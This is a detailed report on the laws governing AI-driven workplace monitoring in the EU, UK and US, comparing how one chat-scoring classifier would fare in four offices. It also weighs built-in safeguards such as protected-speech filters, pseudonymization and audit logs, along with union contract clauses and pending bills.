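Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The penalty can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The ban seems to cover a classifier that looks for anger or disappointment in staff chat.

In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interpreted the ban as covering only emotion inferred from biometric data, meaning data from processing a person's physical or behavioral traits, such as face, voice or gait. The ban does not mention biometric data, but the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from it, and the Commission reasoned that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on such systems. It concluded that the ban covers inferring emotion from how someone types but not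 from written text. Its example of the latter was software that judges the tone of an article, and it did not discuss staff chat. The same reasoning seems to put chat outside the ban, because even very personal written words are not biometric data.

Whether a product is illegal therefore depends on small technical choices. On this reading, the ban does not cover a model that labels an employee "resentful" from the transcript of a video call, but it does cover one that reaches the same label from the employee's voice, or one that combines the words with typing speed or rhythm to judge mood. An employer cannot use the safety exception to look for thieves, because the Commission limits it to protecting life and health and expressly excludes protecting property against theft or fraud.

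Critics can argue against the Commission's reading because lawmakers justified the ban partly by the imbalance of power between employer and employee, which is the same whether software analyzes facial expressions or text. However, the Act's preamble specifically discusses the unreliability of inferring emotions from biometric data, which supports the Commission. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

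The Future of Privacy Forum says it is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions, such as a plan to resign that software infers from someone's face in meetings. It finds the same uncertainty about how the ban treats tools with another main purpose, such as a meeting transcriber that also detects emotions.

### Federal wiretap law in the United States

The main US federal law on private communications, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, forbids intercepting a communication in transit. Its second part, the Stored Communications Act, forbids unauthorized access to messages held by a provider. Frerick and colleagues explain why neither ban gives employees much protection.

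A worker suing under the wiretap rules must show that the employer captured the message while it was being sent. Software that checks an archive every hour, as Purview's Communication Compliance does, arguably doesn't intercept messages. A data loss prevention (DLP) filter that stops an email before it leaves is closer to interception, so the employer would need an exception.

Consent is the easiest exception to meet. Courts usually want evidence that the worker knew what the employer was doing. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that knowing an employer could listen to calls did not amount to consent. But if an employer announces a monitoring program and a worker then uses a work device for private purposes, a court may infer consent. A second exception covers monitoring in the ordinary course of business. It lets an employer listen to a call long enough to learn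 whether it is personal, but the employer must stop if it is. Frerick and colleagues note that courts have not settled whether a call about organizing would count as personal or business. The rule is also hard to apply to software, because software has processed the whole message by the time it can classify it.

The stored-communications rules exempt the service provider, which for company email and chat is generally the employer. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an insurer suspected one of its agents, Richard Fraser, of disloyalty and searched his email on its own server. Fraser said the company had ended his contract because he had complained about it to regulators. The Third Circuit held that the search violated neither part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The insurer had not intercepted the email, which had already arrived, and it was entitled to search its own storage.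 The company's reason for searching did not affect the court's reading of the Act.

Employees are better protected when they use private accounts. *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*, by Adem, Mitchell and Pontious, reviews several cases, including *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), in which New Jersey's highest court ruled for an employee who had written to her lawyer through a personal webmail account on a company laptop. The employer's policy was ambiguous, and the court did not treat the employer's ownership of the laptop as decisive. Government employees can also rely on the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) that a public employer could read texts on work pagers for a legitimate work purpose if the search was not excessive.

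### State notice and automated-decision laws

Some states require employers to disclose monitoring. Since 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to tell new hires in writing, obtain their acknowledgment and post a notice. The attorney general can seek $500 for a first violation and up to $3,000 for a third. Connecticut has similar penalties but lets an employer skip the notice if it reasonably believes employees are breaking the law and that monitoring may produce evidence. Delaware accepts either a one-time notice that the employee acknowledges or a notice each day the employee uses the system, and fines violators $100.

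These laws require employers to disclose that they monitor, but not what they look for. A company that scans email for card numbers and one that searches it for "petition" can both use the same New York notice that all email "may be subject to monitoring". The notice also helps the employer by supporting a consent defense under federal law.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in decisions on matters such as promotion, discipline or dismissal, and has barred them from using it in a way that has a discriminatory effect. An employer that uses AI only to decide whose messages an analyst reads could argue that it is not using AI in such a decision.

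California's rules go furthest. Its Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger businesses since 2023, letting employees ask to see, correct and delete data about themselves, including inferences the employer has drawn, subject to exceptions. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 added two duties.

The first is a risk assessment, which an employer must complete if it uses automated processing to infer things such as an employee's reliability, behavior or performance from systematic observation. Employers have until the end of 2027 to assess monitoring that began before 2026, but they must assess a new system before it starts. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits.

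The second, which applies from January 2027, covers automated decisions about hiring, pay, promotion, suspension or dismissal. Employers must give employees notice beforehand, a way to learn how the system reached its result, and generally either a right to opt out or an appeal to a human. These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. An employer avoids them if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Separate civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, clarify that California's discrimination law covers automated systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years.

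### One classifier in four places

Suppose a company has offices in Berlin, London, Los Angeles and Austin. In late 2026 it wants a language model to read all staff chat and give each person a "disgruntlement" score. A security analyst would then open the messages of the highest scorers. Its handbook says the company may monitor its systems, and the company has no particular suspect.

| | Germany | United Kingdom | California | Texas |
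|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree first | The works council, if there is one | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Assessment before launch | GDPR impact assessment | GDPR impact assessment | Risk assessment | None |
| What staff must be told | The data, purpose and lawful basis | The data, purpose and lawful basis | The data, purpose and retention period | Nothing specific, though notice supports consent |
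| Likely result | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful if the assessment supports it | Lawful unless aimed at protected activity |

**Germany** is the hardest place to launch. A works council would probably refuse, and even if it agreed, the company would struggle to comply with the GDPR. In 2017 the Federal Labor Court considered the dismissal of a web developer whose employer had announced that it would log all use of its systems, then installed a program that recorded every keystroke. The log helped show that he had done private work on company time. The court refused to use it as evidence because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach when it began recording, and it held the dismissal invalid. Reading everyone's chat is arguably as intrusive, and this company also has no concrete suspicion of anyone.

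In London the company could switch the system on without asking anyone, which makes the legal risk easier to ignore. It would still need to show that reading all chat is necessary, and it would need an exception for messages that reveal union membership. British courts may consider the EU rulings of 2022 and 2023 on sensitive data but need not follow them, so the company would have slightly more room to argue there. An employee could complain to the ICO, which can order an organization to stop. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check staff attendance.

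In Los Angeles, the company would have to complete a risk assessment before using the classifier, because it infers employees' behavior from systematic observation. The company could probably do this. The rules on automated decisions would not apply if the analyst really does review the messages and decide. A lawsuit is the larger risk, because California's constitutional right to privacy also binds private companies. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the state's Supreme Court ruled for an employer that had hidden a camera in an office to catch someone using a computer at night. The employer had aimed the camera narrowly, run it after hours, and never recorded the two women who worked there. A classifier that reads everyone's messages all day has none of those limits, though staff who had read a clear notice would have less ground for complaint. California also requires everyone in a confidential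 conversation to agree to a recording, which could be a problem if clients can join the company's chat.

Austin has the fewest legal limits on monitoring. Texas's general privacy law excludes employees, and its wiretap law requires only one party's consent. The state's AI act, in force since January 2026, forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and under the act unequal effects alone do not prove intent. In 1999 a Texas appeals court rejected a privacy claim by Bill McLaren, a Microsoft employee, after the company opened email he had kept in a password-protected folder. The court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages that had passed through the company's network.

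Federal labor law applies equally in Los Angeles and Austin, so the company could not use the classifier to target organizers in either city. Employees in Austin, though, might never learn that the classifier exists.

Even if the company ran the classifier only in Austin, the software would scan some messages from Berlin, because staff in different offices chat with one another. If an engineer in Austin complained to a colleague in Berlin, for example, it would also scan the colleague's reply. To keep German messages out, the company would have to exclude every conversation that includes someone from the Berlin office.

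## Limits that can be built into the tools

An employer can avoid many of these legal problems, and much of the harm to employees, by limiting what its software reads, when it starts scoring someone, who sees the results and how long it keeps them. Vendors already offer several such limits, but the employer's own administrators can usually loosen them. A filter that removes protected conversations is one of the most appealing ideas, but it is also the hardest to build safely.

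### Watching files instead of conversations

The simplest way to avoid reading protected conversations is to monitor what people do with files, not the text of their messages. The engineer's chat about pay would then raise no alert, because no file moved.

The vendor DTEX advertises this approach on a marketing page, *Safeguard privacy while effectively identifying*, where it promises to "focus on activities, not content" and to use fewer intrusive data sources. But the same page describes continuous monitoring of all applications, so the product still collects a great deal of data, and a record that someone spent an hour on a union's website can reveal as much as a message.

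File monitoring does little to protect the accountant, whose copying would still look like theft. It also misses wrongdoing committed through words, such as threats, harassment or a trader's illegal tip. Securities brokers have to review messages anyway. An employer with such a duty could scan text only from the people and channels the duty covers, and rely on file activity for everyone else.

### Waiting for a triggering event

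Software that scores people only after a triggering event, as Purview's standard policies do, does not keep a running ranking of the whole staff. How much this limit protects employees depends on which events count as triggers. A resignation date or a bulk transfer of confidential files has some connection to theft, while a poor review or a run of heated messages mostly identifies people with grievances.

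Microsoft also offers a way around the limit. It says its analytics feature can produce a risk severity and an activity summary for users who are not in any policy. A Microsoft notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal* describes insights into the potentially risky behavior of "every user", shown alongside DLP alerts, Defender alerts and Communication Compliance policies. An administrator has to turn this on. A reviewer reading a complaint about unpaid overtime could then see a summary of the writer's supposedly risky behavior, even though no event had ever brought them into scope.

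### Dropping mood signals

Removing "disgruntlement", negative sentiment and similar signals would stop the software from treating unhappiness as a step toward theft. Frerick and colleagues argue that emotion recognition could never be strictly necessary, because it relies on pseudoscience and because interpreting a worker's mental state is an illegitimate purpose. The second reason is debatable, since an employer may fairly want to know that someone is close to violence. But a classifier for explicit threats serves that purpose better than one for mood. It should flag "I'm going to wipe the server on Friday", however calmly written, but not "I'm really disappointed".

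An employer that switches off a sentiment model may still track mood indirectly, by counting poor reviews as stressors or putting "unfair" on a keyword list. Christl writes that it is quite easy to set up a policy or watchlist to detect employees who complain about working conditions.

Microsoft leaves its risk indicators off by default, so an employer can choose never to turn on those based on messages. But Christl also found an incentive to turn more on, because Purview's compliance dashboard scores each organization, and setting up insider-risk management could add up to 12 points. A compliance manager who reports that score to executives has a reason to expand monitoring that is unrelated to any threat.

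### Leaving out union, legal and regulator channels

An employer could set the software to ignore email to the SEC, the NLRB, unions, employees' lawyers and the company's own reporting hotline. This would protect an accountant who reports from a work account.

Existing settings allow some of these limits. Administrators of Communication Compliance can choose which channels to scan and narrow a policy to specific domains, according to Microsoft. Insider Risk Management can also ignore files that contain chosen types of sensitive information. Microsoft's stated purpose for that setting was to reduce "signal noise" rather than to protect employees, according to its notice, reposted in Handsontek's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal*.

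Lists of addresses miss most organizing. A new union may have no email domain, an organizer may use a personal account, and the engineer's message went to a teammate over ordinary chat. An employer that adds one union's address during a campaign may have to explain how it knew which union to add, so including many unions from the start is safer.

A complete exemption would also help thieves, since anyone with a friend at a law firm could send files there. The employer could keep blocking transfers of its most valuable material, such as source code, to every outside address. That would stop some thieves, but it would also stop a whistleblower whose evidence is in the source code.

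### Filtering out protected speech

To protect conversations in ordinary chat, the software would need a filter that reads the text and discards alerts about protected topics. But the filter would have to detect talk of organizing before it could discard the alert.

A message's text alone is often not enough to determine whether the law protects it. A filter would therefore have to look for topics such as pay, hours, safety, unions and reports of wrongdoing, and discard more messages than the law requires.

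The filter would still miss some messages. Microsoft's own classifiers cover 12 languages and handle evasive spelling only in a basic way. A filter with the same weaknesses would not protect workers who chat in other languages, or organizers who use code words because they expect the company to be reading.

Suppose a threat classifier flags 1,000 messages in a month, including 200 protected complaints. A filter meant to remove those complaints before investigators see them catches 90 percent of them and wrongly discards 5 percent of the other messages. It keeps 180 complaints from investigators, who still open the remaining 20. It also discards 40 other messages, one of which might be a real threat.

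If the software labels those messages and stores them, the employer has a file of 220 messages with the writers' names attached, and about 82 percent of them are protected complaints. A better filter makes this worse, because the file becomes a more accurate list of people who complain about pay and conditions. A filter that caught 99 percent of the complaints and wrongly removed 1 percent of the other messages would let only two complaints through, but 96 percent of its stored file would be protected complaints.

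| | Discard the alert at once | Label it and store it |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer holds afterward | The original message in the ordinary archive, with nothing marking it | A searchable set of protected messages and their writers |
| Checking for mistakes | Hard, because the discarded alerts are gone | Easy, because a reviewer can reread them |
| If an employee later alleges retaliation | The employer has less knowledge to misuse, but also fewer records to prove the filter worked | The labels could show what the employer knew |

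Discarding messages immediately is safer for employees, provided the software does not count the discarded messages by team or location. Whole Foods scored its stores on the risk of unionizing without reading any messages, and a monthly count of discarded pay complaints at each store would give a company similar information. The filter should also run only on messages that another classifier has already flagged. Otherwise it would have to classify every conversation about pay in the company.

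An outside auditor could test such a filter with invented messages. This would measure its mistakes without keeping a record of real complaints, though the results might not hold once employees' language changed.

Two problems would remain even with a perfect filter. In the EU and the UK, software that recognizes a message as union business has already processed sensitive data, so the employer would need a legal exception even to discard the result. In the US, employees who learn that the software can recognize talk of a union may not believe the company discards it, and may stop discussing unions.

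No vendor appears to advertise a filter of this kind. Microsoft lists four privacy principles for Purview's insider-risk products: pseudonyms, access controls, explicit opt-in by administrators, and audit logs. None of them depends on what a message is about. An employer can get much of the benefit more safely by scanning less text, because there is then less to filter.

### Hiding names

Pseudonymization stops an analyst from recognizing a colleague and treating an alert more harshly or leniently as a result. Purview replaces names with codes by default for certain roles, including insider-risk analysts and investigators.

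The protection has many gaps. According to Microsoft, administrators can turn it off with one setting, which then reveals the names of everyone with a current or past policy match. Even while it is on:

- The triage agent's dashboard shows the real names of people with prioritized alerts.
- Names remain visible inside files and in the data attached to them.
- Alerts exported through Microsoft's programming interface or to its legal-discovery product carry real names, although exports to spreadsheet files keep the codes.
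- The "data risk graph", an investigation feature, does not work, which gives employers a reason to turn the codes off.

In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a newer change that lets analysts read an employee's prompts to an AI system, and the answers, even when names are hidden. Microsoft presented it as a way to give investigators more context. A prompt about the engineer's own pay gap would probably reveal who wrote it.

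Other products do less to hide names. Christl found no function in Sentinel, Microsoft's security-log system, for hiding names from analysts as of April 2024. Defender for Cloud Apps can encrypt user names, but an administrator can look up a known person's encrypted name and start investigating from there, so the encryption doesn't protect anyone a manager already has in mind.

A stronger version would require two people from different departments to agree before anyone sees a name, and would record their reason. In a 2017 presentation for German customers, Forcepoint said that employers could set up checks by several people and meet a works council's requirements. Christl did not assess whether the product matched these claims.

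### Choosing who sees the alerts

If HR and labor-relations staff never see the alerts, they cannot use them against organizers. This limit would also help an honest employer show that the person who decided on a dismissal knew nothing about the employee's protected activity. At National Captioning, which had no such separation, the president passed the union chats to the head of human resources.

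Purview can assign some of these jobs to different people. Administrators write policies but cannot open alerts or cases, which investigators can open without being able to change the policies. Global administrators, who control the rest of an organization's Microsoft business software, have no access to the insider-risk tools by default.

But an employer can undo the separation in several ways. Christl describes a single role group whose members can view and change almost everything in Insider Risk Management. Microsoft recommended it as the easiest way to get started, and Christl argues that this undermines the company's own privacy model. A similar role in Communication Compliance lets people write policies and review every match. Administrators can also let investigators change a policy's indicators and thresholds while reviewing an alert. And Purview's permissions no longer apply to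 data once someone exports it to another system.

The software also cannot detect whether the person in an investigator's role works in labor relations. The employer decides who fills that role, and in a small company one manager may handle security, HR and discipline.

Keeping HR out completely is unrealistic because HR has to deal with harassment. Under a workable rule, a separate reviewer would send HR only confirmed misconduct and the messages that prove it. If a harassing message appears in a thread about a petition, HR would receive the message but not the list of signers.

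### Human review, search logs and deletion

Human review can catch a classifier's mistake before someone loses access or a job. Microsoft promises human review, but not of the signals that feed a risk score. Frerick and colleagues want reviewers to have training and the authority to override the software, and they warn against employers pressing reviewers to approve whatever it recommends.

Human review also intrudes on employees' privacy, because someone has to read the message. An automatic system that wrongly flags a private complaint and then drops it may do less harm than a careful investigator who reads the whole thread. Reviewers could limit this harm by checking file activity first and opening messages only if the activity looks serious.

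Logging every search deters a manager from looking for "union" or "petition", and gives the employee evidence if a manager does it anyway. Purview's insider-risk log includes who changed a policy and who viewed a person's activity, and Christl reports that nobody can disable it. This protection depends on who reads the log. Christl doubts that employees can trust an organization to audit itself, and wants independent auditors or employee representatives to do it.

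The records may also expire too soon. Christl found that Microsoft's general audit log kept records from email, file storage and identity systems for a year and records from its other systems for 180 days, unless the employer paid for or chose a longer period. A record of the search that led to a dismissal could disappear around the time the employee files a charge with the NLRB.

Early deletion prevents an employer from searching old complaints for a reason to fire someone. It also limits the damage if an outsider steals the files. But it can destroy evidence an employee needs, and some employers, such as brokers, must keep messages for years. An employer can reduce the conflict by deleting the text of dismissed alerts within weeks and keeping the record of who searched for what for several years, since that record contains much less about employees and much more about the people monitoring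 them.

### Telling employees

Disclosing monitoring lets employees move private conversations elsewhere, challenge the monitoring if they think it is illegal, and bargain over it if they have a union. The disclosure has to be more specific than the usual handbook statement to be useful. For example, employees can work out what they can safely do from a notice that the company scans outgoing files for customer data, does not scan chat for mood, and deletes dismissed alerts after 30 days.

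A specific notice may also help a thief. Employers can reasonably keep secret the number of files that sets off an alert, but a thief gains little from learning that the company does not search for talk about pay. Disclosure doesn't need special software, so the limits of an employer's product are not a valid reason to withhold it.

### Whether voluntary safeguards are enough

David Walton, a partner at Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that they can be. Walton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace*, argues that AI monitoring does not inherently threaten the right to organize, and that its legality depends on its purpose and how the employer carries it out. Walton recommends four safeguards:

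- Employers should tell workers what data they collect, how they analyze it, who sees it and how long they keep it.
- Managers should learn to recognize protected activity, and call HR or lawyers before acting on it.
- The software should restrict who can search for union-related terms and log every query, and company policy should ban scoring workers on organizing.
- Employers should forbid retaliation, audit disciplinary decisions for signs of it, and punish managers who break the rule.

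These are sensible, and the third addresses the clearest abuse. The second conflicts with keeping HR away from alerts, though a manager who already knows about a petition still needs advice from someone.

Walton argues that self-regulation works better than blanket restrictions and that government rules may lag behind the technology or stifle it. Walton also argues that banning all monitoring would weaken workplace safety, data security and efforts to stop discrimination. That is a good argument against a total ban, but few critics propose one. Walton testifies that companies with structured governance avoid legal trouble, but offers no evidence of how many employers restrict searches for union terms or whether those restrictions hold during a union campaign.

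Frerick and colleagues want legal duties instead. Their main proposal to the NLRB is a sliding scale, which builds on work by the law professor Charlotte Garden and on Jennifer Abruzzo's withdrawn memo GC 23-02. The most intrusive monitoring, such as constant audio recording in break rooms or real-time scoring of behavior, would be presumed unlawful unless special circumstances made it necessary. Less intrusive monitoring would be presumed lawful if the employer had a legitimate purpose and workers could not show that it was meant to deter protected activity. A rule that blocks card numbers would probably be presumed lawful. A continuous risk score for every employee could be presumed unlawful, though vendors would certainly dispute that.

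They also want monitoring to be lawful only if the employer discloses it, unless the employer shows a specific need for secret monitoring. They want states to adopt a data minimization rule, under which an employer could collect only what was strictly necessary for a defined purpose and would have to use the least intrusive method. An employee's consent could not override the rule. Workers could sue, and the employer would have to prove that it had not misused their data. The laws would also cover supervisors and independent contractors.

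The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Walton's closing recommendations include "requiring transparency and governance" for AI systems that affect workers. They differ most over the consequences for an employer that ignores the safeguards. Purview's documentation supports the case for outside enforcement because it shows that the people who could misuse the tool can often switch off its protections. But a presumption that makes ordinary security scoring hard to defend could push employers toward cruder measures, such as blocking all file sharing.

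Business groups have resisted such laws, especially those that let workers sue. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required notice and human review when employers used automated systems in discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it restricted the tools too broadly and required notice for even harmless ones.

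### What unions have negotiated

A union can win limits without new legislation and enforce them through arbitration. AFSCME's *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), training material from a large public-sector union, suggests a clause that bars an employer from implementing, expanding or modifying electronic monitoring "without prior notice and bargaining with the Union". The words "expanding" and "modifying" matter most for software, because without them an employer could install a leak detector with the union's agreement and add a mood classifier a year later without further bargaining.

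The Machinists union (IAM) starts its model language with a complete ban on surveillance. If negotiators can't get a ban, the union's *Protecting Worker Privacy* recommends that they ask for a right to know about surveillance and a clause that defines its purpose and scope.

Signed union contracts vary widely in how much they limit surveillance. NLRB Research's *CBA Research Memo* found some that let management install surveillance as it would any other tool, as long as it notifies the union. At the other end, a contract between a plumbers' local and the National Fire Sprinkler Association bans company apps on members' own phones if the apps can track location.

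The best-known limit on punishment comes from UPS. Solomon, a reporter for the trade publication FreightWaves, wrote that the Teamsters' tentative agreement in 2023 required UPS to negotiate before introducing new technology, and that the union's president said the company could not use data from any technology to discipline drivers. Members ratified the contract that August. A ban that broad would be hard to apply to insider risk, since the data showing that someone copied a customer database may be the only proof of it. A clause barring discipline based on the content of chat, except for threats and harassment, would fit better.

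Many technology clauses concern who does the work and may not cover monitoring. CWA, the communications workers' union, reports that its NewsGuild members have ratified 58 contracts with language on AI in newsrooms, and that members at POLITICO won an arbitration over AI that management introduced unilaterally. Microsoft must notify CWA members when AI affects their work. A classifier that reads their chat might not require notice, because it gives the company information without changing how they do their jobs.

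Frerick and colleagues list a 2026 dispute in which the union at The New York Times accused the company of secretly using AI to monitor employees' performance, and filed both contract grievances and a charge with the NLRB. The union could win the grievances even if the charge fails, because an arbitrator can find that the company broke the contract whether or not protected activity was involved.

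Nobody knows how common such clauses are. For the UC Berkeley Labor Center, Kresge (2025) reviewed more than 500 contracts and collected technology provisions from over 175 of them in *Negotiating Tech*, but the inventory offers examples, not a random sample. Equitable Growth (2026), a Washington research group, notes that comprehensive data do not exist and surveyed union members instead.

About 38 percent of the 1,634 union members surveyed reported at least one provision on automated management or surveillance in their contracts, according to the tables in Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). The rest reported none or did not know. The share ranged from 17 percent in AFSCME to 55 percent in the service employees' union, SEIU, though some unions had fewer than 60 respondents. Members may not know their contracts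 well, and a limit on cameras in trucks would count the same as a limit on reading email. Only about 6 percent of US private-sector workers belong to a union.

### Bills in Congress and the states

The Stop Spying Bosses Act is the bill that comes closest to regulating insider-risk tools. *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (Senator Markey's office, 2026) announced the bill on June 18 together with the No Robot Bosses Act, which would restrict automated decisions about hiring, discipline and dismissal and give workers a right to a human manager.

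The *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would forbid employers to collect or use employee data to identify union supporters, monitor protected concerted activity, or find people who have reported or plan to report the employer for breaking the law. It would cover public agencies, contractors and any employer with at least 11 workers, so it would protect many people whom the National Labor Relations Act does not. Monitoring for permitted purposes, including network security, would have to use the least invasive method and cover the fewest people. Employers would have to disclose who can see the data and generally delete it within three years after someone leaves.

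The bill would also ban predicting an employee's behavior, emotions or beliefs that are "unrelated to the work". A vendor would argue that anger at an employer is related to work, so the ban might not cover disgruntlement scores. The bill might allow a filter that discards protected messages without identifying anyone, but storing those messages under their writers' names would be much harder to defend.

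Two parts of the bill would cause trouble for security teams. The bill would forbid employers to collect data about off-duty employees, including at home. Read literally, this could cover the log of a download that an employee made from home at 2 a.m. It would also require employees to opt in to each transfer of their data to a service provider, unless another law requires the transfer. Many companies run their security monitoring on a vendor's cloud, so an employee who was stealing data could avoid that monitoring by not opting in. Congress could fix both problems with a narrow exception for file and access logs, without weakening the ban on searching for organizers.

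Neither bill has moved far. All the Senate sponsors are Democrats except Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. In late summer, the bill-tracking site LegiScan still listed the Senate version of the Stop Spying Bosses Act in committee (*Stop Spying Bosses Act*, 2026), and it showed the same for the No Robot Bosses Act. The House version went to three committees on June 23, according to LegiScan. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January lapses, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

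States have enacted weaker rules. Frerick and colleagues describe a 2026 Maine law that requires employers to disclose surveillance before it begins and lets employees refuse to install data-collecting apps on their own devices. Starting in 2027, Colorado will require notice and a chance for human review when an automated system materially influences an employment decision that goes against someone. Connecticut has passed a similar notice rule. None of the three laws directly forbids employers from using monitoring data against organizers.
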